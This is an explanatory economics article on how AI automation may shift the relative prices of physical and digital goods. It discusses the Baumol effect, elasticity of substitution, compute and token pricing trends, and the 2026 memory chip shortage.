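# Relative prices of physical and digital goods under widespread AI automation

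## Relative prices and the two kinds of goods

Artificial intelligence (AI) lowers the cost of information work, such as writing software, analysing data or giving advice. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describe a transition from an economy where human intelligence is the bottleneck to one where intelligence is abundant. A house or a nurse's visit takes some intelligence to produce, but it also takes land, materials or a person's time, which may not become abundant at the same time. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, predicted in *Three Observations* (2025) that many goods will eventually become dramatically cheaper, while land and luxury goods may rise in price by even more. Whether such a forecast comes true depends partly on whether prices are measured in dollars, hours of work or other goods.

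### Prices in goods and prices in work time

The relative price of a good is its price in units of another good. If a loaf of bread costs $4 and a coffee costs $2, the relative price of a loaf is two coffees. It is still two coffees if both dollar prices double.

Relative prices can move in ways that a general impression of cheapness hides. Cox and Alm (1997), in *Time Well Spent*, an essay for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, measured American prices in the hours and minutes a person must work to pay them. Scott Burns, in *No Rain On This Parade*, lists some of their figures. In 1919 a three-pound chicken cost 2 hours and 37 minutes of work and a pound of ground beef cost 30 minutes. By 1997 the chicken cost 14 minutes and the beef 6. Both foods had become far cheaper in work time. But a pound of beef cost about a fifth of a chicken in 1919 and more than two fifths of a chicken in 1997,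 so the price of beef measured in chicken more than doubled. Chicken had simply improved faster. (Economists call the general pattern, in which goods with slow productivity growth become dearer relative to the rest, the Baumol effect.)

The price of beef measured in chicken is one divided by the price of chicken measured in beef, so when one falls the other must rise. "Everything gets cheaper" therefore cannot be true of all relative prices. It can be true of prices measured in work time, but only if wages rise relative to the price of every good. If AI lowered hourly wages faster than it lowered the price of bread, workers would have to work longer to buy bread even though its dollar price had fallen.

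Average affordability can also improve while important items become less affordable. *Hours, Not Dollars* (Centre for Independent Studies, 2026) reports that average hourly wages in the United States rose faster than consumer prices between 2000 and 2025, so the average basket of purchases cost less work time. But housing, education and health became less affordable even relative to wages, according to the report, which also covers Australia. The sectors that became more affordable tended to be ones whose output firms can trade and scale up.

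### What limits the supply of each good

A digital good is a good or service delivered as information, such as software, analysis, a design or online advice. A physical good is one that needs matter, space or bodily presence, such as food, housing, machines or nursing. Physical goods are too varied to share one price trend, so it helps to group them by what limits their supply.

| Kind of good | Examples | What limits supply |
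| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital goods | software, analysis, online advice | the work of making the first copy, and the compute to run it |
| Manufactured goods | cars, clothing, robots, chips | factories, machines and materials; firms can add more, but building takes time |
| Land and energy | a city plot, farmland, electricity | the fixed amount of land; fuel, power stations and grid connections, which grow slowly |
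| Human time | nursing, live music, a lesson in a classroom | the number of people and the hours in their day |

Compute here means the chips, memory, data centres and electricity that run AI systems, measured by the calculations they can perform. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) lists specialised compute capacity, land and human attention as things whose supply is fixed or adjusts slowly. A digital good can therefore be scarce for as long as the chips it depends on are scarce.

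Most purchases fall under several rows of the table. A house combines land, manufactured materials and the builders' time. A medical visit is even harder to classify, because software can read a scan and propose a diagnosis, but somebody still has to press on the abdomen and draw blood. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, classify work as physical if a person could not do it virtually. By that test, surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching are physical, although all three are intellectually demanding. They cite the significantly worse results of school districts that taught online during the pandemic as a sign that being in the room is part of what a school provides.

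Estimates of the digital share of the economy vary widely with the definition. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) puts software alone at about 2% of US output. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), all cognitive labour makes up half of the economy's inputs. Kording and Marinescu use telework as their measure, and report that 60% of workers could do their jobs remotely at the height of the pandemic. The telework figure probably overstates the digital share, because some remote work goes into physical goods, such as a bridge that an engineer designs from home.

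Chips are hard to classify. Kording and Marinescu count computing hardware as part of AI capital, and in one of their simulations AI capital doubles every six months while physical production stays fixed. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) instead counts compute and robots as physical capital. The choice matters because, if chips are physical capital, AI's growth depends on how fast factories can make hardware, and it becomes hard to defend the assumption that AI multiplies while the physical economy doesn't grow.

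### Rivalry, marginal cost and scarcity rent

A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's. *Paul Romer* (Jones 2019) gives a gallon of gasoline and an hour of a doctor's time as examples of rival goods, and calculus as an example of a non-rival one, because any number of people can use it at once. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990) made this distinction central to the theory of economic growth. It treats program code as non-rival but excludable, because copyright law or encryption can keep people who have not paid from using it.

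AI has features of both kinds of goods. A trained model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, but each answer it produces occupies a chip that cannot answer anyone else in the meantime. Not everything economists know about software therefore applies to AI services, and Song's model treats the automated good as cheap to reproduce but rival.

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering on the design of a disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with a $10 million factory and 100 workers. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design, so only the design has a marginal cost of zero. A marginal cost near zero does not imply a price near zero. The firms in Romer's model charge more than marginal cost, because a firm that didn't would never recover what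 it spent on the design.

Scarcity rent is income above the cost of providing an asset, which the owner receives because the asset is in limited supply. The owner of a plot in a city centre earns it because nobody can make more land there. Competition normally reduces high profits by drawing in new supply, which is why a shortage of cars ends sooner than a shortage of central locations.

### Why a price and its share of spending can part ways

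When a good becomes cheaper, people buy more of it. Whether they spend more or less on it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers or producers replace one thing with another when relative prices change. An elasticity of 2 means a 1% fall in the relative price of digital goods raises the quantity of digital goods bought relative to physical goods by about 2%. If the elasticity is below 1, the two kinds of goods are complements, like cars and tyres.

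Write p for the price of digital goods in terms of physical goods and σ for the elasticity. If σ is constant, the ratio of quantities moves in proportion to p^(−σ), and the ratio of spending, which is price times quantity, moves in proportion to p^(1−σ). Suppose p falls to a hundredth of its old level:

| Elasticity σ | Digital quantity relative to physical | Digital spending relative to physical |
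| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10 times higher | a tenth of what it was |
| 1 | 100 times higher | unchanged |
| 2 | 10,000 times higher | 100 times higher |

Jones and Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), found that the share of US private business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although a chip now holds some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. They consider the decline consistent with an elasticity below one. That elasticity doesn't explain the earlier rise, which most likely happened because firms were still finding new tasks to hand over to computers. Household spending shows the same pattern, with many times more going to housing, transport or health care than to computers and software, as AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out.

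AI's own share was still growing in 2025, but much more slowly than its output. Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* reports an estimate that the AI sector produced about $250 billion that year and that its quality-adjusted output grew by roughly 2,600% a year. Revenue grew only moderately, because the price of a given level of capability fell almost as fast as output rose.

It is uncertain how far below one the elasticity lies. Jones and Tonetti assume 0.3 between tasks, and the studies they cite put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7. Kording and Marinescu borrow a capital-labour estimate from manufacturing and apply it to physical and intelligence output. That is a reasonable starting point, but the estimate describes how factories substitute machines for workers, and it could be far off for substitution between video calls and business travel, for example.

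The extreme case of complements is a weak link, a task so essential that it limits production however abundant everything else is. For example, the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986 because rubber seals became brittle in the cold, and better software would not have helped. According to Jones's slides, weak links earn high returns because they remain scarce.

Spending shares also shift when people get richer, even at constant prices. Income elasticity is the percentage by which spending on a good grows when income grows by 1%. If a family's income rises by 10% and it spends 15% more on restaurant meals and 4% more on groceries, the income elasticities are 1.5 and 0.4, and restaurant meals become a larger share of its budget.

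The labour share is the part of total income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of assets. Jones and Tonetti report that in US private business from 1950 to 2023, the labour share averaged 65% and the capital share 35%. The labour share was 80% in retail trade and 43% in heavily mechanised agriculture.

Spending on digital goods also affects what land earns. In Song's model, land rent is a fixed proportion of the resources left after the economy has paid for automated goods. If total resources are 100 and automation cuts spending on automated goods from 40 to 10, the remainder grows from 60 to 90 and land rent rises by half. But if lower prices lead people to buy so much more that spending rises to 60, the remainder shrinks to 40 and rent falls by a third. The unit price falls in both cases. The fixed proportion is an assumption about tastes rather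 than a finding, but the example shows that cheaper AI doesn't necessarily raise land rent. For the same reason, Song speaks of abundance only when total spending on the automated good, and not just its price, falls towards zero.

### Three stages of automation

Prices will depend on the order in which machines take over different kinds of work. In the first stage, AI takes over thinking work, while people still do most physical work. In the second, AI-controlled robots take over physical work too. In the end state, full automation, machines can do every productive task, including making and repairing machines.

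Kording and Marinescu expect thinking work to be automated before physical work because AI is getting cheaper much faster than robots. By their figures, the price of having AI do a given task halves roughly every six months. The price of the average industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving about every thirteen years. The robot series dates from 2021, so its last few years are a forecast. An employer who can replace either an analyst or a warehouse worker will usually start with the analyst, and in Kording and Marinescu's baseline model people then move into physical jobs.

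Each stage of automation loosens different limits on supply. Early on, human thinking work drops out of the cost of digital goods, but physical jobs such as roofing still require people. Once robots can do those jobs, the number of robots limits supply until machines can build more machines without human help. After that, land, energy and raw materials remain scarce, as do relational services, which are worth more to buyers because a human provides them.

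The order is a tendency, and some individual jobs will not follow it. Jones's slides contrast ride-hailing drivers with radiologists. AI may take over every task of the drivers, even though driving is physical work. Reading scans is not physical, but radiologists do much more than that, and their number and pay have both grown. Kording and Marinescu use "full automation" for the point at which AI does all intelligence tasks, with people still employed in the physical sector. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* orders its stages by AI's relation to human thinking, with AI first a tool, then a substitute in some tasks, and finally a substitute in all essential ones, so an economy could reach the last stage with very few robots.

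In December 2026 the first stage is well under way in software and much less advanced elsewhere. Jones noted in May that Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.5 had outscored every human on the company's two-hour coding exam. Current models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Robots for varied physical work are still mostly in trials. Employment has changed less than the technology. In August the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement of workers, though the employment gap it links to AI among young workers had widened to 19%.

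## Why goods that are harder to automate become dearer

So far, AI has raised hourly output far more for programmers than for roofers or nurses. The standard theory of how such a gap affects prices comes from *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967), a paper on the finances of American cities. It divides the economy into activities where output per hour of work keeps rising and activities where it rises only occasionally. Baumol thought the difference depended on whether customers were paying for the work itself, as they do in teaching and live music. People who buy an air conditioner don't care how many hours of work went into it, so manufacturers can keep cutting those hours. But a half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour to perform, and neither critics nor audiences would welcome an attempt to reduce that.

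Baumol treated the distinction between activities with slow and fast productivity growth as a matter of degree. Jets let a professor from New York lecture in California with less time lost to travel, and recordings are a close substitute for concerts. An activity can therefore move from the slow group to the fast one, and AI may move parts of teaching and medicine in that direction.

### Two sectors that pay the same wage

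In Baumol's model labour is the only cost, and workers can change sectors, so both sectors pay the same hourly wage W. An hour of work in the slow sector always produces a units. An hour in the fast sector produces b·e^(rt) units at time t, where r is the growth rate of productivity. The cost of one unit is the wage divided by output per hour:

- slow sector: C₁ = W / a
- fast sector: C₂ = W / (b·e^(rt))

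Dividing the slow sector's unit cost by the fast sector's cancels the wage and gives C₁/C₂ = b·e^(rt)/a. If prices are proportional to costs, the slow sector's good becomes more expensive relative to the fast sector's at the rate r, whether wages rise, stay flat or fall.

Wages are part of how relative prices change. In Baumol's example, pay and productivity in the fast sector both rise by 2% a year, so the cost per unit there stays flat. Employers in the slow sector have to match the pay rise to keep their workers, but their productivity doesn't grow, so their cost per unit rises by 2% a year. This happens even to well-run schools and orchestras.

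If productivity grows in both sectors, the price of physical goods relative to digital goods follows the ratio of digital to physical productivity. Suppose, for illustration, that productivity grows 30% a year in digital goods and 2% a year in physical goods, and that an hour of work initially produces one unit of either.

| | At the start | After ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital units per hour of work | 1 | 13.8 |
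| Physical units per hour of work | 1 | 1.22 |
| Price of a physical unit, in digital units | 1 | 11.3 |
| Work needed to buy a digital unit | 60 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| Work needed to buy a physical unit | 60 minutes | 49 minutes |

The physical good trades for about 11.3 times as many digital goods as it did ten years earlier ((1.30/1.02)^10 ≈ 11.3). It also takes 18% less work to buy than it did then, and nobody in this economy has become poorer.

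The assumption that physical and digital jobs pay the same wage is the one most likely to fail while AI spreads. Baumol defended it as a long-run tendency, arguing that pay in one activity can lag behind pay in another, but not indefinitely. When pay differs, the relative price is the productivity ratio multiplied by the wage ratio. If AI displaced programmers faster than they could retrain as electricians, and physical jobs came to pay twice as much per hour as digital ones, the physical good in the example would cost 22.6 digital goods instead of 11.3. The pay gap would narrow as people changed trades.

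### From prices to spending

Let P be the price of physical goods in digital goods. By the rule given earlier for a constant elasticity of substitution σ, spending on physical goods relative to digital goods moves with P^(1−σ). Starting from an equal split, the physical share of spending is therefore P^(1−σ) / (1 + P^(1−σ)). With the same growth rates as before:

| Elasticity σ | Physical share after ten years (P = 11.3) | After twenty years (P = 128) |
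| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 92% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 92% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.8% |

Because labour is the only cost, these percentages also give the share of workers in the physical sector.

Baumol worked through the case where the elasticity is one. Spending shares then stay constant, and the slow sector's output shrinks towards zero as a proportion of the fast sector's. If the slow sector keeps its share of a constant workforce, its output doesn't fall in absolute terms, so Baumol overstated the result when he concluded that such activities might ultimately vanish. Output does fall when the elasticity is above one, because workers then leave the slow sector. Baumol's examples of declining activities, such as running stately homes and making clothes to measure, presumably had close substitutes and therefore an elasticity above one. He expected education and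 retailing, which people find hard to do without, to take up a growing share of the economy.

He also considered a society that keeps the two outputs in fixed proportion. Workers then move from the fast sector to the slow one. Total output grows at r times the share of workers still in the fast sector, so growth falls towards zero when the slow sector has no productivity growth of its own. Growth models with weak links build on this result.

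In *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, Helland and Tabarrok (2019) argue that the Baumol effect must fade as the sector with slow productivity growth comes to dominate the economy, since wages cannot grow faster than musicians' productivity once most workers are musicians. This holds for prices measured against the average basket of purchases. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price of the physical good in the example rises relative to the whole basket by about 13% a year at first, and by about 6% a year after a decade, because the basket by then consists mostly of physical goods. But its price measured in digital goods keeps rising by 27% a year.

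### The effect of higher incomes

Cheaper digital goods make people richer, and richer people don't simply buy more of everything in the old proportions. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, estimated the effects of prices and incomes together. They divided the economy into agriculture, manufacturing and services. Up to a constant, their formula for spending on a sector relative to spending on manufacturing is:

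log(spending ratio) = (1 − σ) · log(price ratio) + (1 − σ)(ε − 1) · log(real consumption)

The price term is the one already derived, written in logarithms. In the income term, ε measures how strongly demand for the sector responds to income, with manufacturing's ε set to one. When σ is below one, a sector with ε above one grows relative to manufacturing as people get richer, even if relative prices stay the same.

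Comin and colleagues estimated σ at 0.26 among American households between 1999 and 2010, and at 0.57 across 39 countries since the Second World War. The cross-country estimate stayed below one in every specification they tried. When its total spending was 10% higher, the average American household spent 12% more on services, 8.3% more on manufactured goods and 3.7% more on food eaten at home.

They then calculated how far prices and incomes explain the movement of workers between sectors within each country. For agriculture relative to manufacturing, prices accounted for 2% and incomes for 98%. For services relative to manufacturing, prices accounted for at most 27% and incomes for at least 73%. An earlier version, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2015, revised 2019), put the contribution of incomes at over 75%. These percentages are shares of the within-country change the model predicts, and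 its predictions capture only 57% of the total variation in services employment relative to manufacturing.

Timo Boppart had earlier found that prices and incomes mattered about equally in the United States. Comin and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to his demand formula, in which buyers respond less to prices as the economy grows. When they fitted both formulas to the same artificial data, his attributed four times as much of the change to prices as theirs did. But they had generated the data from their own kind of formula, so the exercise mainly shows how much the answer depends on the formula. It seems safe to conclude that incomes matter a great deal, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

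The three sectors do not correspond to physical and digital goods. Services include housing, health care and restaurant meals, but also television subscriptions. Groceries are as physical as housing, but their share of spending falls as people get richer. If a household's total spending doubled at unchanged prices, its grocery bill would rise by only 29% at an elasticity of 0.37, and the share of groceries in its budget would fall by about a third. Growth driven by AI would probably shift spending towards housing and health care and away from food.

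Health care is a disputed case. Robert Hall and Charles Jones argue that people rationally spend a larger share of their income on health as they get richer, and projected that Americans would want to spend 30% or more of their income on it by 2050. Helland and Tabarrok object that this explains why people buy more care but not why care costs more. They also cite a study of American oil booms in which Daron Acemoglu, Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo found that health spending rose proportionally less than local income. Studying local booms may miss national effects, such as the invention of new treatments as the whole country gets richer. Helland and Tabarrok's objection about prices is stronger than this evidence on spending. In Baumol's model, a shift in demand moves workers between sectors but does not change relative prices, because the growing sector can hire more people at the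 same wage. Demand changes relative prices only if the supply of some input, such as land, cannot grow with it.

### Prices since 1950

American price history broadly fits the theory. Helland and Tabarrok used Bureau of Economic Analysis data to compare inflation-adjusted prices in 1950 and 2016.

| Good or service | Real price in 2016 (1950 = 100) |
| --- | --- |
| Higher education | 586 |
| Elementary and secondary education | 534 |
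| Health care, legal and other professional services | more than 300 |
| Car repair | 175 |
| New cars | about 50 |
| Home appliances | about 14 |

Cars make a good test because the product is the same in both rows. Factories make cars, while mechanics repair them one at a time, and the price of a repair relative to that of a new car rose about three and a half times. Cars also need fewer repairs than they did. Microwave ovens show how far the price of a manufactured good can fall. The first domestic model cost $1,295 in 1955, or about $11,600 in 2016 dollars, and by 2019 a better one cost $129.

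Helland and Tabarrok compared 139 industries between 1987 and 2016 and found that prices rose most where multifactor productivity grew least. Multifactor productivity growth is the part of output growth that cannot be explained by growth in labour, capital, energy, materials and purchased services. Computers had large productivity gains and falling prices, while in pharmaceuticals productivity fell and prices rose. William Nordhaus had found the same pattern in 2008, using data on fewer industries from 1947 to 2002.

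Part of this correlation may be an artifact of measurement. Statisticians estimate an industry's real output by dividing its revenue by a price index. If the index misses an improvement in quality, it overstates the price rise and understates productivity growth by the same amount. This pushes the industry's data towards the combination the theory predicts, slow productivity growth and rising prices. The problem is bigger for medicine than for steel. But it probably doesn't account for the whole pattern, because unmeasured improvements in hospitals are unlikely to have kept pace with productivity growth in factories.

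### What the Baumol effect leaves unexplained

Unequal productivity alone cannot increase the hours someone must work to buy a good. In Baumol's model, an hour's wage buys the same quantity of the slow sector's good if that sector's productivity stays flat, and more if it improves. Yet BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported that the prices of American health care, childcare and education had risen sharply relative to workers' wages since 1997, while food, clothing, cars and electronics had become cheaper. Something besides unequal productivity must have contributed to those increases.

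Helland and Tabarrok say schools and hospitals have become dearer partly because they employ many graduates, whose pay rose faster than other people's. Among the 139 industries they studied, prices rose most where productivity grew slowest and graduates made up the largest share of the workforce. Bus driving has hardly become more productive either, but it employs workers whose relative pay has fallen. Schools have also hired more teachers per hundred pupils since 1970, and many more classroom aides, which raises the cost of a year's schooling even at constant wages.

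Other economists blame policy. Kling, in *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered*, suggests that government drives up prices by subsidising demand and restricting supply. He concedes that health spending has risen at the same rate in most developed countries, which seems to count against this explanation, but notes that patients in most of those countries pay little out of pocket, so their policies may not differ much. Econlib's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High* accepts the Baumol effect but argues that public spending greatly amplified it by raising demand for teachers and doctors, and therefore their wages.

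Helland and Tabarrok's main reply to explanations based on rising costs is that Americans bought more education and medical care per person as prices rose, whereas waste or heavy regulation should have led them to buy less. This is a good argument against waste as the whole explanation, but not against subsidies, which raise prices and quantities together. They also found almost no relationship between an industry's price growth and the growth of regulation. Price growth was weakly related to market concentration, but that relationship disappeared when they left out tobacco and petroleum. But their regulation index is based on the text of the Code of Federal Regulations, so it leaves out state licensing of doctors and local zoning.

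Helland and Tabarrok attribute some high prices to causes other than the Baumol effect. New York and Los Angeles pay 2 to 10 times as much to build a subway line as cities in other developed countries do. Residential construction also needs a great deal of labour, yet its cost has risen by only about 40% since 1950, so slow productivity growth cannot be the main reason subways cost so much. They point instead to union contracts that require inefficient methods and to a legal system that gives many parties a veto. The 40% figure excludes land, which makes up much of the price of a house in an expensive city and lies outside Baumol's model.

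### When labour is no longer the shared input

Land, energy and machines enter the theory once goods have more than one input. Under competition, the growth rate of a good's price is the average growth rate of its input prices, weighted by their shares of its cost, minus the growth rate of its productivity. The price of physical goods in digital goods therefore grows at the sum of two things:

- digital productivity growth minus physical productivity growth
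- for each input, its share of physical costs minus its share of digital costs, times the growth rate of its price

In Baumol's model, labour is the only cost in both sectors, so cost shares do not differ and only productivity affects relative prices. Comin and colleagues list differences in capital intensity and technological progress as standard reasons why relative prices change.

Under full automation, most goods have no wage cost, except services that people want from other people, so steel mills no longer have to raise pay to keep workers from leaving for software companies. But Baumol's algebra only requires an input that both sectors buy at the same price, and that input could be electricity. If a kilowatt-hour produces much more software every year but melts only slightly more steel, steel becomes more expensive relative to software. The rate depends on the two productivities, because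 the price of electricity cancels out just as the wage did.

Differences in cost shares can change relative prices even if productivity grows at the same rate everywhere. Suppose land makes up 40% of the cost of housing and none of the cost of software, and that land rents rise by 5% a year relative to the prices of all other inputs. The price of housing relative to software then rises by about 2% a year, or 22% over ten years. Even a good that is very easy to automate could become relatively expensive if it uses a lot of land or energy.

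Graduates' rising pay helped to push up the price of education. By the same reasoning, AI could reverse this trend well before full automation. If AI lowers graduates' pay relative to that of tradespeople, schooling could become cheaper relative to roof repairs, even if teachers use no AI in the classroom.

### The first years of adoption

A higher input price can also outweigh a productivity gain for a while. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper that gives the authors' own views, models an economy where only one sector, which accounts for 30% of spending, adopts AI. In the model, prices adjust slowly, wages cannot fall in money terms, and in the baseline neither workers nor machines can move between sectors.

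In one experiment, AI makes workers in the adopting sector 3% more productive at the tasks they already do. This lowers the sector's costs and its price, so the other sector's good becomes relatively dearer, as Baumol would predict. In a second experiment, machines become able to do 34% of the tasks instead of 30%, which would raise output at full employment by the same amount. Each firm can save money by automating the extra tasks. But the stock of machines is fixed, so when all the firms want more at once, the cost of renting them rises enough to outweigh the saving. If the central bank leaves interest rates alone, the automated good becomes roughly 0.6% dearer on the paper's figures.

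Interest rates also affect relative prices. Both experiments leave some workers in the adopting sector unemployed, and the central bank can bring them back to work by cutting rates, which raises spending across the economy. The adopting sector has idle workers, so it responds mostly with more output, while the other sector is already at full employment and raises its prices. Restoring full employment takes a cut of 1.48 percentage points when AI makes workers more productive and 3.34 points when it replaces them. With cuts that large, even the automating sector's good ends up relatively cheap again. Brault and colleagues find that cuts of 0.44 and 1.05 points are enough if workers can change sectors freely.

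Free movement of capital helps less, because when AI replaces workers, machines flow into the adopting sector and become scarce in the other. This raises the other sector's costs and increases the necessary rate cut to 4.09 points. When AI makes workers more productive and the elasticity of substitution between the two goods is 0.5 instead of one, households spend a larger share of their money on the good that is becoming more expensive. This pushes its price up further and makes full employment harder to restore.

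All these figures come from a calibrated model rather than from data on firms that have adopted AI. The rise in the automated good's price also depends on assuming a fixed stock of machines, which is fair over the time it takes to build a data centre but not over a decade. Brault and colleagues acknowledge that if firms can add machines quickly enough, rental costs rise less and the automated good may become cheaper from the start.

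## What sets the price of digital goods and of computing

For digital goods made by AI, the machines that matter most are chips. The price of one task, such as checking a contract, covers the compute it uses, a contribution to the cost of training the model, and profit:

price of a task = (chip-hours per task × price of a chip-hour) + training cost per task + profit

Suppose that checking a contract takes three minutes on an H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the rent at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, so the task costs 14 cents in compute. That rent has to cover the owner's electricity and buildings as well as the chip. Only the rent is a real figure, and the other numbers are illustrative. If the developer spent $1 billion on training and expects to sell 20 billion such tasks, each must contribute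 5 cents towards training. At a price of 25 cents, 6 cents of profit remain. If the developer sold ten times as many tasks, the training cost per task would fall to half a cent, while compute would still cost 14 cents.

Training costs rise by a factor of 3.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so developers need to sell rapidly growing numbers of tasks to keep the amount each task must contribute to training constant. They may not recover these costs, because once a model exists, a developer facing strong competition would rather sell a task for 15 cents than lose the sale, even though 15 cents pays for almost none of the training.

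### Copying a program and answering a question

Once an AI has finished writing a program, running it takes no further AI compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an AI that can replicate the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If 10,000 people use the interface, the AI work costs $5 per person, and each additional user adds only the tiny cost of serving one more visitor to an ordinary website.

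When an AI advises people on their own tax returns, it has to read each return separately, so every answer uses chip time that can't serve anyone else. The price of made-to-order digital goods like this therefore cannot stay below the cost of their compute, while the price of reusable ones can fall almost to zero as the number of users grows. Cheaper AI may also shift some goods from reusable to made-to-order, if people start asking for software written just for them.

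### The price of AI output at constant quality

AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text. Models differ in how many tokens they need for a task, so the price of a token is a poor guide to the price of the task. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low-effort setting needed about 5 million. The total cost fell to about a third, but the number of tokens fell to less than an eighth, so the price per token must have nearly tripled.

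Overall, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold per year. At the faster rate, the $50,000 interface would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports the same range for the price of a given benchmark score. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, measures the price of tokens instead and finds that it halves every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones.

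| What the buyer gets | Price divided each year by | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A given score on a benchmark | 5 to 10 | Epoch AI; *The Price of Progress* |
| A token from an economy model | 1.9 | Du |
| A token from a mid-range model | 1.6 | Du |
| A given amount of chip performance | 1.5 | Epoch AI |

Token prices fall more slowly than the price of a benchmark score because this year's cheap model is also better than last year's. Chips explain only a small part of the decline. The decline is 5- to 10-fold and chips improve 1.5-fold, which leaves a factor of 3.4 to 6.7 for better software, smaller models, thinner profit margins and other causes.

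Thinner margins probably account for some of the fall in AI inference prices. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* compares all models with openly licensed ones. Any cloud company can run an open model, so the price of using one should stay close to the cost of compute. Prices fell significantly less among open models than among all models, which suggests that competition, as well as efficiency, has been lowering the prices of closed models. Developers rarely cut the price of an old model, so most of the savings go to customers who switch to newer models.

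The 5- to 10-fold figure may be too optimistic for everyday work. Developers often train a small model to imitate a large one's answers, a method called distillation. Epoch AI notes that such models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. It also expects that models below some size cannot do long, varied tasks, however well they imitate a larger one. This limit would eventually slow the decline.

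### Why bills rise while prices fall

If a company pays $1 each for 1,000 tasks, and a year later pays 20 cents each for 10,000, its bill has doubled. The extra tasks may be ones nobody would have bought at the old price or ones no model could do before.

New abilities tend to be expensive at first. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent progress depends heavily on letting models produce longer outputs. This raises the cost of every use, and unlike the cost of training, it cannot be spread over more users. Epoch AI accepts much of this but replies that the cost of any given ability soon falls. Both can be right, because a customer who is happy with last year's abilities will pay less over time, while one who always wants the newest model will keep paying launch prices.

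Spending on chips shows the same pattern for the whole industry. By Epoch AI's figures, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 implies that spending rises by about 68% a year. AI models also improved, so buyers wanted more compute at any given price, and the rise in spending therefore does not refute the evidence for an elasticity of substitution below one.

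### Two histories of computing prices

For most of its history, computing has fallen in price faster than its use has grown. Jones plots computing's share of American value added from 1985 to 2025, which has fallen since the late 1990s, and concludes that "rapid price declines dominate". If the price of a calculation halves every 18 months, as in one common version of Moore's law, buyers must purchase 59% more calculations each year to keep their dollar spending constant. In an economy growing by 5% a year in money terms, they must purchase 67% more to keep computing's share of income constant.

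In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, described Moore's law more gloomily, saying that the value of computation halves every 18 months because people are running out of uses for it. Buyers keep adding computers until the last one is worth only what it costs, so as the price falls, the value of the last use falls too.

In the same conversation, Patel said that an H100 cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though chips had become much better and the world had far more compute. Patel's explanation is that smarter models make an hour of compute more valuable. A chip that once ran models that wrote passable emails can now run newer models that write and test a program, so customers bid more for it.

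The claim that the rent has risen needs some caution, because Patel gave no prices. For mid-October 2026, EconoTimes reports an index of actual transactions at $2.74 an hour and a median advertised price of $3.53, which is 29% higher. A gap that large could hide a three-year rise if the earlier figure were an advertised price and the later one a transaction price. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the rent of an H100 was rising again by the end of November, and puts Nvidia's newer B200 at $9.52 an hour.

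Even a flat rent would be surprising, because performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. After three years, new chips offer about 3.3 times as much performance for the same money. If rents followed purchase prices, an old chip would have to rent for about 30% of its original rent to compete.

AI answers can be cheap even when chip rents are high. If better software cuts the chip time for a task to a sixth while the rent rises by 20%, the compute for that task costs a fifth of what it did before.

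### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory makes up a large part of the cost of computing. The two main kinds are DRAM, which holds what a computer is working on, and NAND flash, which stores files. Data centres, laptops and phones all need both. Associated Press' *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (July 2026) quoted an estimate by JPMorgan Chase economists that some memory chips would cost up to five times as much at the end of 2026 as in 2024.

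Consumers soon paid more as well. The Business Times' *AI boom drives memory chip prices to 'insane' levels in US* (2026) reports that memory chips that sold for $100 six months earlier cost $300 in June. American prices for software and computer accessories, which official statistics combine, were 14.5% higher in May than a year before, a record increase. In late June, Apple raised the prices of Macs and iPads, by as much as $300 according to AFP's *Apple hikes MacBook and iPad prices*. The company blamed the memory shortage, according to ABC News' *Apple increases prices for Macs and iPads* (2026).

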